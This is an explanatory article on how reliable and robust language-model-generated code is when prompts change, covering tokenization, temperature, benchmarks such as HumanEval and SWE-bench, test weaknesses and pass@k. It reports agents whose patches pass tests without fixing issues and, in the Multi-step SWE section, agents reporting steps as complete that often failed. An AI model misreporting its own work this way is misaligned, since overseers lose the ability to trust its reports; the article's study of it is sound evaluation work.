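# Reliability and robustness of code generated by language models when the prompt changes

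## Code generation from prompts, and what reliable and robust mean

Code generation means using a language model to write programs from a description in ordinary language. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. The training text includes a lot of source code, so a likely continuation of a program's description is the program itself. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing. People word the same task differently, mistype, and leave things out, so anyone who depends on the code has reason to ask how often it is correct and whether it stays correct when the prompt changes a little.

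### From prompt to program

A separate component, the tokenizer, splits the prompt into tokens, which are fragments of text from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives only these tokens. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the fragments that most often appear next to each other in a large corpus. The splits therefore depend on frequency in that corpus, not on the grammar of the programming language.

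A compiler, by contrast, splits `x+1` into a variable, an operator and a number however the programmer spaces it. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, give an example of an error this mismatch can cause. They asked a model to translate a program containing `.factorial`, which its tokenizer split into `.factor` and `ial`. The translation was wrong because it named the function `comb` and later referred to it as `combin`. Adding a space after the dot doesn't change the program's behaviour, but it changed the tokens to the dot and the whole word, and the model then translated the program correctly.

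Tokenizers also vary between models. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), the same Python prompts average 117 tokens for CodeLlama (70B) and 100 for Qwen3-Coder (30B), so a given typo may well break up different tokens in each model.

From the tokens so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

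$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends at a special end token or at a stopping rule. (Many current models write out some reasoning before the program, and coding agents also read files and run commands. All of that text goes through the same loop and influences the code that follows it.)

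The number $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Temperature 0 is shorthand for always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. It reports that, for one small version of Codex, a temperature of 0.2 worked best when a single program had to be right, and 0.8 worked best when at least one of 100 had to be right. More variety helps in the second case because only the best attempt counts.

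At any temperature above 0, the same prompt can give a correct program on one run and an incorrect one on the next. Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that the 12-billion-parameter Codex would write a correct program for each of three tasks. It was 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a string. If a tester runs an original and an edited prompt once each and the second fails, the failure may therefore be due to chance alone.

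Greedy decoding mostly removes that source of noise, though rounding in the hardware can still make runs differ, so the effect of an edit is easier to see. Suppose that at one point in a program the model gives `==` a probability of 0.52 and `!=` a probability of 0.47. Greedy decoding picks `==`. If someone rewords the prompt and the probabilities shift to 0.48 and 0.51, the program now contains `!=`, and the model conditions every later token on it. If the probabilities had started at 0.95 and 0.04, the same shift would not have changed the choice. A small edit to the prompt therefore often leaves the program unchanged, but occasionally changes it a lot.

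A change in tokens doesn't always change how a model interprets a prompt. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) cites work arguing that a model's early layers can reassemble familiar words from fragments. That would help explain why many misspellings don't make a model's output worse.

### The parts of a prompt

Here is a small prompt in Python for a function that checks a list for repeated numbers:

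```python
def all_distinct(data):
    """Return True if no number occurs twice in data.
    data holds at most 100,000 integers.
    >>> all_distinct([3, 8, 1])
    True
    >>> all_distinct([3, 8, 3])
    False
    """
    seen = set()
```

The first line is the signature, which fixes the function's name and its inputs. The text between the triple quotation marks is the docstring, Python's standard place for documentation. It opens with the description of the task. The sentence about 100,000 integers is a constraint. It matters because comparing every pair of numbers, which is fine for a short list, takes about five billion comparisons at the limit. Two examples with their expected results follow. The last line is existing code, the start of a solution that the model has to continue. Existing code can also be a finished helper function or, for an agent, an entire codebase.

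An edit can change any of these parts, and the information in them overlaps. Someone who read only the two examples would probably guess the task. This overlap doesn't always make up for a clumsy description when a model writes the code.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, a test of how code models respond to altered prompts, show a case with nearly this task. The model was InCoder-6B, and the prompt had a signature, a one-sentence description and three examples. The description asked for a function to "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not" (the slip, "are" for "or", is in the original). InCoder answered with

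```python
return len(set(data)) == len(data)
```

which is correct. Converting a list to a set drops the duplicates, so the two lengths agree only when there were none. Wang and colleagues then paraphrased the description by machine-translating it into another language and back, which produced a request to "see if all numbers differ from each other". The signature and the examples stayed as they were. This time InCoder wrote `!=` in place of `==`, and the function returned True exactly when it should have returned False.

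The paraphrase was, if anything, better English than the original, so bad wording can't explain the reversal. The new program also gets all three examples in its own prompt wrong. InCoder is a 2022 model that is weak by current standards, and Wang and colleagues picked the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen, let alone in the models of 2026. It does show that a small change in wording can, even when the task stays the same, produce a program that runs without errors but does the opposite of what the user asked.

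### Reliability and robustness

InCoder generated correct code for the original prompt, so a test using only that prompt would have recorded a success. Reliability is how often the generated code is correct, including over repeated runs of the same prompt, while robustness is how much of that correctness remains when the prompt changes.

The distinction is standard in engineering. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, takes both definitions from an international standard. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". For code generation, the given conditions include the exact prompt, and the variety of circumstances includes the other ways a person might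 have written it.

A model can be high in either reliability or robustness and low in the other. In an invented example with 100 tasks, model A solves 90 from the original prompts, but after a paraphrase it solves only 54 of those 90 and none of the other 10. Model B solves 40 from the original prompts, and after the paraphrase it solves 38 of those 40 and none of the other 60. A is reliable on the original prompts but not robust, while B is robust but not reliable. One simple measure is prompt robustness, defined in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) as accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.95.

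A solves more tasks than B even on the paraphrases, 54 to 38, so B's robustness does not make it the better model. A model that solves few tasks has few to lose when the prompt changes, so a robustness figure is meaningful only alongside the reliability figure it came from. B is more predictable, because a prompt that has worked once will probably still work after minor rewording. With A, a successful test of one prompt is weak evidence that the next version will work.

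Studies define these terms differently. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as the umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they deliberately keep all four separate from accuracy. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails has $p=0$ and gets a perfect score of 1. This is sensible for their purpose, since such an agent is easy to plan around, but the agent is completely unreliable if reliability means how often the code is correct.

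### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that remove information

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a prompt, made to see whether the correctness of the code changes. The unchanged prompt is the original prompt (Wang and colleagues call it the nominal prompt), and each altered version is a variant.

The meaning of a failed test depends on the kind of perturbation. A meaning-preserving perturbation, such as a paraphrase, a typo or a different indentation style, doesn't change which programs are correct, so the original unit tests still apply and a program that fails them is wrong. An information-removing perturbation deletes or blurs a requirement, so more than one program fits the prompt. The model may then choose a reasonable interpretation and still fail the original tests. Such a failure shows that the model didn't guess what the prompt's author intended, which is worth knowing,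 but it isn't an error in the same sense.

They can be hard to tell apart. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) altered a contest problem that asks for the smallest possible sum of $n$ distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to $k$. One variant deleted the words "distinct positive". Taken literally, this variant has no answer, because the sum can be arbitrarily low when negative numbers are allowed. But it kept an example that gives 18 as the answer for $n=5$ and $k=4$. A careful reader can see that 18 is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and infer the missing words. Whether a deletion removes information therefore depends on what the rest of the prompt contains.

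The opposite problem appears in the same study. Another variant of this task only substitutes vaguer words, under a rule that it must preserve all explicit constraints, but one substitution changes "integers" to "numbers". This drops a requirement, because if fractions are allowed, the sum can get arbitrarily close to zero without ever reaching a minimum. Most readers, and probably most models, would assume whole numbers anyway, but a tester who scores this variant as meaning-preserving is relying on that assumption.

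### The task collections

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from a few public benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with tests. The benchmarks vary a lot in how much text they give the model.

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published along with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems. The model receives a function's signature and a short docstring and has to write the body. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem check the result. Akli and colleagues report that the descriptions average 231 characters, so if a sentence is damaged, the rest of the description can do little to make up for it.

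*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of 974 short Python tasks written by crowd workers. Each task usually has a one-sentence description and three tests, and the prompt includes the tests. Some descriptions were ambiguous, so Austin and colleagues checked and edited a subset of 426 tasks by hand.

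LiveCodeBench takes its problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each, so testers can evaluate a model only on problems newer than its training data. It had 511 problems as of May 2024, with about 17 tests each (Jain, Han and colleagues, *LiveCodeBench*, 2024). The collection keeps growing, and Akli and colleagues drew 1,055 problems from it. LiveCodeBench's prompts are much more detailed than HumanEval's and typically include a full description, explicit constraints, worked examples and the input and output format.

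SWE-bench Verified tests agents on existing software. It is a subset of *SWE-bench* (2023), which collected 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 of these issues, which software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase but not the tests, which check that the issue is fixed and that nothing else broke. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that many of the remaining tests reject correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

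*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 larger tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from companies' private code, and 858 stay hidden as a check on overfitting. The prompts add a list of requirements to the problem statement and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. The reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the prompt omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce. It also withdraws its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

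## Deciding whether a generated program is wrong

Counting errors requires a way to tell wrong programs from right ones, which testers call a test oracle. For generated code, the oracle is usually a suite of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A program can fail for reasons as different as a missing colon and a misread requirement, so it helps to separate the checks it must pass.

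### Five checks in order

Take the function `all_distinct` again, which should return True if no number occurs twice in a list. A program for it first has to parse, meaning that it follows the grammar of the language. This one doesn't, because its first line lacks a colon:

```python
def all_distinct(data)
    return len(set(data)) == len(data)
```

If a program contains a syntax error, Python reports it and runs none of the code. Faults found at the later checks are semantic errors, meaning that the program parses but doesn't do what the user asked.

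The program then has to run to the end without crashing:

```python
def all_distinct(data):
    return len(set(data)) == data.size()
```

Java's lists have a `size()` method and Python's don't, so this version crashes as soon as anyone calls it. Python looks for the method only when it reaches the line, whereas a Java compiler rejects a call to a missing method before the program starts. The same mistake can therefore count as a compilation error in one language and a runtime error in another. Testers usually set a time limit as well, so a program that never finishes also fails here.

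Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 programs, written by seven models in four compiled languages, that had failed to compile or had crashed. They used a language model to classify the causes and validated its classifications by hand. They observed that generated code often omits basic checks on its input or on memory use. Such a program can run normally on ordinary inputs and crash on an unusual one, so compiling and running once without a crash is weak evidence that it is correct.

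A program that runs must also return its answer in the right form:

```python
def all_distinct(data):
    print(len(set(data)) == len(data))
```

Suppose a generated function, `all_distinct`, works out the right answer but prints it instead of returning it. The caller then receives `None`, Python's empty value. A careless test can miss this fault. For example, `assert not all_distinct([3, 8, 3])` passes because Python treats `None` as false.

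Functional tests then check whether the answer itself is right:

```python
def all_distinct(data):
    for i in range(len(data) - 1):
        if data[i] == data[i + 1]:
            return False
    return True
```

The loop compares only neighbours, so the function returns True for `[3, 8, 3]`. Several papers list faults like this. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) has ten categories, including misinterpretation (the code departs from what the prompt intended) and "silly mistakes" such as redundant conditions, which may be harmless on their own. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) found 17 types of non-syntactic mistake in the output of two leading models, including ten that earlier studies had missed. Both lists cover models from 2024 or earlier, so they are more useful as checklists than as a guide to what current models get wrong.

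Finally, new code has to leave intact what already worked:

```python
def all_distinct(data):
    data.sort()
    for i in range(len(data) - 1):
        if data[i] == data[i + 1]:
            return False
    return True
```

Sorting puts equal numbers side by side, so this version returns the right answer for every list. It also reorders the caller's list. If the list held temperature readings in chronological order, any code that plots them afterwards will plot them in the wrong order, and no test that checks only the return value will detect the problem.

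Benchmarks built on existing software use two groups of tests for this reason. *ROBO-SWE* (Haratian, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 236 issues from robotics projects, calls them fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the fix. An agent resolves a task only if its patch (the set of edits it submits) passes both groups.

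A test failure may come from the machine and not the code. When Haratian and colleagues graded 14 tasks at a time on 12 processor cores, the developers' own fixes failed on 15 tasks, but 11 of these passed on an otherwise idle machine. This happened even though the team had run every test two or three times before admitting a task and had discarded unstable results.

### Why passing is weaker than being correct

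A correct program gives the right result for every valid input, but a test suite tries only a few, so a wrong program can pass. For example, the version of `all_distinct` that compares only neighbours would pass a suite consisting of `[3, 8, 1]` and `[3, 3, 8]`. How often a benchmark accepts wrong programs depends on how well its test inputs are chosen.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes an incorrect program that passed all of HumanEval's tests for its task. The task was to return the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The common elements in the tests were small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4. Python's standard implementation places small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division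 by 8, so these happened to come out in order. When both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, the 8 has remainder 0 and incorrectly comes out first.

Liu and colleagues used EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to an existing benchmark, to find that input. EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs and asks for more demanding ones. It then repeatedly alters these inputs according to their type: it adds or subtracts 1 from a number, removes or repeats an item in a list, or deletes or repeats part of a string. Because a random change can produce an input the task doesn't allow, the researchers wrote preconditions for the functions, such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates them. It runs the reference solution and the generated program on the remaining inputs and compares their outputs.

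This raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6, by Liu and colleagues' count, to 764.1. They re-scored 26 models using pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. The largest drop in score was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. The ranking also changed, as two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the extended ones. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions turned out to be wrong.

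The models Liu and colleagues tested are now outdated, but one result is still useful for writing tests. They also built a reduced suite by choosing tests that together reached the same branches of the code, caught the same deliberately planted bugs, and rejected the same wrong programs from other models as the full suite did. The reduced suite averages 16.1 tests per task and detects errors about as well as the full one. So the original suite was weak more because of which inputs it contained than how many.

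### Patches that pass without fixing the issue

Tests for whole codebases have the same weakness, where the consequences are harder to spot by reading the code. Someone filed an issue requesting that a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. SWE-bench's test for the fix only covered data with missing values in both. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed, so it passed the test but failed whenever only x had a missing value.

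Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found this case by having GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran each test on the developers' fix and on agents' patches that had already passed. Where the results differed, two of the researchers inspected the patch and the test by hand. They found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

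SWE-bench also made errors when reading test results from a text log, because its parser mishandled entries that ran over two lines. In one task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. These faults affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks, and fixing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes. With both corrections, Yu and colleagues counted 169 wrongly passed patches in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset.

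The top ten entries on the Verified leaderboard each lost only 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, but that was enough to tie first and second place. These figures are minimums because the method can only catch errors in tasks that at least one agent appeared to solve, and only when GPT-4o wrote a test that exposed them.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, arrived at a larger number. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere can pass. When they ran all of the projects' functional tests on the passing patches of three agents, 7.8% of the patches failed, and the agents' scores dropped by an average of 4.5 points. One of the agents, OpenHands, appears in both studies with a score of 53.0%. Yu and colleagues' corrections lower it to 51.8%, and running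 the full developer tests lowers it to 49.2%. Running these existing tests is therefore the easiest improvement to make.

Wang, Pradel and Liu next looked for wrong patches that pass even the full suite. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model both the agent's patch and the developers' fix and prompts it to write a test that passes under one and fails under the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

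For example, when automatic evaluation was switched off, the mathematics library SymPy rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) with an error about imaginary coordinates. The function that extracts a number's imaginary part was returning an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even when its value is zero. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is nonzero. The agent CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let SymPy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

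A patch can behave differently from the developers' version without being wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in dispute. In one such case, a patch let users save a matplotlib figure to a file but lost the figure's link to its drawing surface when they reloaded it, while the developers' version kept the link.

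Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from the 22 wrong patches that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by a little over 6 points. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The true figure depends more on what the people who filed the issues wanted than on better tests. The agents in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rate of current agents' patches may be quite different, though the gaps in the tests don't depend on the agent.

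### Testing in both directions

Most tests are based on what the program should do. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024) points out that such tests can detect errors of omission, where required behaviour is missing, but not errors of commission, where the program does something nobody asked for. Malicious code is the extreme case. A tester who works from the requirements has no particular reason to try the input that triggers the unrequested behaviour.

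A remedy is to generate tests from the program under suspicion as well. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, do this to compare two Java programs, $P$ and $P'$. They generate one set of test inputs from each program, $TS(P)$ and $TS(P')$, and run both programs on all of them. They record a failure if the outputs differ anywhere:

$$\exists\, d \in TS(P) \cup TS(P') : P(d) \neq P'(d)$$

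Suppose that $P$ is a correct reference solution for `all_distinct`,

```python
def all_distinct(data):
    return len(set(data)) == len(data)
```

and that $P'$ is a model's attempt, with a precaution that the prompt never requested:

```python
def all_distinct(data):
    if any(x < 0 for x in data):
        raise ValueError("negative number")
    return len(set(data)) == len(data)
```

Test generators commonly look for inputs that make every line of a program run. The inputs `[3, 8, 1]` and `[3, 8, 3]` are more than enough to run every line of the reference, and the model's program answers both correctly. Running every line of the model's program requires a list with a negative number, such as `[-1]`. On that input, the model's program raises an error and the reference returns True. The prompt allowed any integers, so the model's program is wrong, but only the tests generated from it show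 this.

Additions like this one are common. Of the 77 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu examined, 21 differed from the developers' fix because the agent added or changed behaviour that the developers left alone, and only 4 because it omitted a change. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong. The researchers also tried CoverUp, a tool that writes tests from the reference version alone. It produced tests for 40 of 133 patches, but none of those tests distinguished the agent's patch from the developers' fix. PatchDiff, which uses both versions, distinguished the two for 56 patches. Part of this gap arose because CoverUp had trouble running the projects.

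If two programs agree on every input in two-way testing, that is only evidence that they always behave alike, because no procedure can decide this in general. A disagreement may also involve an input that the task never allowed. If the prompt had promised positive integers, the extra check in the example would be harmless, so EvalPlus's preconditions matter here too.

In this comparison, Paul and colleagues use the program that the model wrote for the original prompt as $P$, rather than a reference solution. $P'$ is the program it wrote after the wording changed. The test therefore detects a change in behaviour, which is not necessarily an error. It records a failure if the original program was wrong and the reworded prompt produced a correct one, and a success if both programs are wrong in the same way. A tester who wants to check correctness has to use a trusted solution as $P$.

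### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also fail correct code, which was a large part of OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. It concluded that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious defects in their tests or descriptions. These were the hardest tasks, so the percentage doesn't carry over to the whole benchmark, but those 82 alone would make up about 16% of its 500 tasks.

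In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail. For example, one task for the code checker pylint was to make diagrams show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem but uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task describes only a missing root of an equation, but its tests come from a change that fixed three separate issues. Models often fixed the issue described and failed on the other two.

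A model can pass tests like these from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes.

OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting the benchmark too, but it remains in use. For example, *SkillForge* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer collections can have the same defect. An automated check of ROBO-SWE flagged 26 of its 236 tasks because their tests use a name that the issue never mentions, so Haratian and colleagues call their scores provisional.

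Weak and over-strict tests don't simply cancel out. Suppose a share $c$ of a model's programs is correct, and the tests reject a share $a$ of the correct programs and accept a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The measured pass rate is then

$$m = c(1-a) + (1-c)\,b$$

Suppose the tests reject a fraction $a = 0.1$ of correct programs and accept a fraction $b = 0.2$ of wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time then scores 41%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 83%. Weak tests mainly raise the scores of poor models, and over-strict tests mainly lower the scores of good ones. This would help explain why researchers worried about weak tests in 2023, and why OpenAI was more concerned about strict ones in 2026.

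Test errors also affect comparisons between prompts. If $a$ and $b$ are the same before and after a change to the prompt, the measured drop in accuracy is the true drop multiplied by $1-a-b$. In the example, a fall from 90% correct to 30% would appear as a fall from 83% to 41%, which is 42 points instead of 60. Imperfect tests thus tend to hide part of a model's sensitivity to wording. They can also exaggerate it. If the new wording omits a name that the tests require, $a$ rises, and the model appears to have got worse even if it writes correct programs as often as before.

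### Faults that functional tests miss

Even a perfect functional test suite would cover only part of code quality. He (2026) and nine co-authors reviewed 114 studies and sorted the problems of generated code into nine dimensions. The published list, *Taxonomy of Quality Issues*, includes correctness, security, compliance (copyright and privacy, for example), maintainability, and robustness, which here means handling abnormal inputs gracefully rather than withstanding changes to the prompt.

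Tests can catch some of these problems if someone thinks to write them. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) stresses that functionally correct code can still have performance bottlenecks. A version of `all_distinct` that compares every pair of numbers passes any test with short lists but would fail a test with 100,000 integers and a time limit. Security needs separate tests with inputs an attacker might enter.

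Running a program doesn't show how maintainable it is, meaning how easily people can change the code later. Testers instead use static analysis tools, which examine the source code without executing it. These tools look for likely bugs and for "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as duplicated or needlessly complicated code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study that found style and maintainability problems in close to half of ChatGPT's solutions to Java and Python tasks. It also cites work by Sonar that found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass@1 and the number of issues in the solutions that passed. Sonar sells static analysis tools, so it has a commercial interest in that result, but the result is still a good reason to measure maintainability separately and not infer it from a high pass rate.

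## Measuring how often a model fails on unchanged prompts

A tester has to compare a drop in accuracy after a prompt change with how often the model fails on the unchanged prompts. To measure that baseline, the tester gives the model each original prompt several times, checks every program and calculates the fraction that fail.

### From repeated runs to a rate

Suppose a model writes $n$ programs from one prompt and $c$ of them pass the tests. The estimate of pass@1, the chance that a single program is correct, is simply $c/n$. For larger $k$, the paper that introduced Codex uses an estimator that has since become standard:

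$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to draw $k$ of the $n$ programs, and the numerator counts the draws that contain only wrong programs, so their ratio is the chance that a random draw contains no correct program. If fewer than $k$ programs are wrong, no such draw exists and the numerator is 0. The tester computes this for each task and averages over the tasks.

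With $n=10$ and $c=8$, pass@1 is $1-2/10=0.8$. Pass@5 is 1, because only two programs are wrong and any five must include at least three correct ones. The same kind of counting gives the chance that all five are correct:

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{56}{252} \approx 0.22$$

Estimating the chance of success as $p=c/n$ and computing $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a result that is too low on average. Take a task that the model solves half the time, with $n=k=2$. The true chance of at least one success is 0.75. Two runs produce zero, one or two correct programs with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these outcomes, which average 0.625, while the estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. The estimator is still rough for any single task, because its errors cancel out only over many tasks. If the true chance of success in the earlier example were 0.8,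 five new programs would all be correct with probability $0.8^5$, or 0.33, not the estimated 0.22.

Which metric to use depends on how the programs will be used. Pass@5 suits a developer who generates five versions of a function and has good tests to choose between them, while pass@1 suits one who will use the first version generated. The all-correct rate matters when a system does the same kind of job repeatedly and nobody checks the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that a supervised workflow that can select among alternatives may justify pass@k, while unsupervised work is a reason to require that all $k$ trials pass. For agents, *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues for using the probability that a single attempt succeeds, estimated from a modest number of repeats. One agent run can involve dozens of tool calls, so engineers rarely run an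 agent fifty times and keep the best result.

The ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether a task counts as solved when at least one run succeeds or only when every run does. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested agents five times on each of its expert-written engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with only 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another agent benchmark, requiring all three runs to pass instead of at least one lowers scores by a factor of two to three.

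Pass@k also assumes that the user can recognise the correct program, and a model's reports of success are a poor substitute for tests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave agents long tasks made up of 5 to 15 dependent steps. Steps that an agent reported as complete, with no shortcomings named, still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, with failure rates of 26% for those steps and 43% for all steps, but a user who picked an attempt because it was reported as successful would still often pick a wrong one.

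### Why the same prompt gives different results

Testers often set the temperature to 0 to avoid the random draws that make runs differ, but some models don't allow this. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't change GPT-5's temperature.

Even greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable on real hardware. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect how the hardware splits up the sums. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore get a different completion just because of the other requests in its batch. Some GPU routines also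 add partial results in whatever order the parallel threads finish. Special routines can make the output bit-for-bit identical, but testers usually can't control whether a commercial service uses them.

These rounding differences are tiny, and most have no effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several GPUs, batch sizes and models, and found that probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. Greedy decoding can choose a different token when the top two are nearly tied, like `==` at 0.52 and `!=` at 0.47 in the invented example.

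The first systematic study of this for code was *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* by Ouyang and colleagues. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) reports that it found significant variation in correctness, style and complexity when the same request was repeated. The version of ChatGPT it tested is long obsolete, but newer models also vary between runs. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), Atil and colleagues ran five models in 2025 with settings that were supposed to be deterministic, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Their eight tasks tested reasoning and knowledge, not programming, so the size of the effect may not be the same for code.

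There is more direct evidence for coding agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated the SWE-bench Verified evaluation ten times for each combination of model, scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and temperature, and concluded that a gain of 3 percentage points on a single run could be due to chance. *SWE-NFI* (2026) asked agents to improve existing code without changing its behaviour. Over five identical evaluations, the share of changes that left behaviour intact ranged from 62.7% to 68.6% for Codex (OpenAI's current agent, not the 2021 model) and from 67.1% to 71.9% for Claude Code. Claude Code was about five points better on average, but the ranges overlap, so a single run of each agent could have put Codex ahead.

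A model's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score, within 0.4 points from run to run, but its results on any given task varied more than any other model's. The changes on individual tasks offset each other in the total. Someone studying prompt changes task by task who relied on that total would have underestimated how much results vary when the prompt stays the same.

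Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 tasks that an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted 4.8 times each on average. The agent solved 17.7% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, 49.8% on every attempt, and 32.5% on none. The average pass rate was 59.3%. If every task had had that same chance of success, the agent would have solved about 99% of them at least once in five independent attempts, and only 7% all five times. So most failures are systematic, and repeating the prompt helps much less than the average pass rate would suggest.

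The remaining tasks can still distort a test of prompt changes. Two runs of a task with pass rate $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Al-Haque and Johnson's pass rates have a mean of 0.593 and a standard deviation of 0.455, so two runs would disagree on about 7% of tasks on average. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a task with few attempts can look consistent by luck. A tester who ran each original prompt and each edited prompt once would therefore see the result change on at least about 7% of tasks, even if the edit had no effect.

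### How precise a benchmark score is

Repeated runs deal with the randomness of the model, but a benchmark is also a small sample of the tasks people might give it. Suppose a model solves 148 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, or 90.2%, with one run each. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

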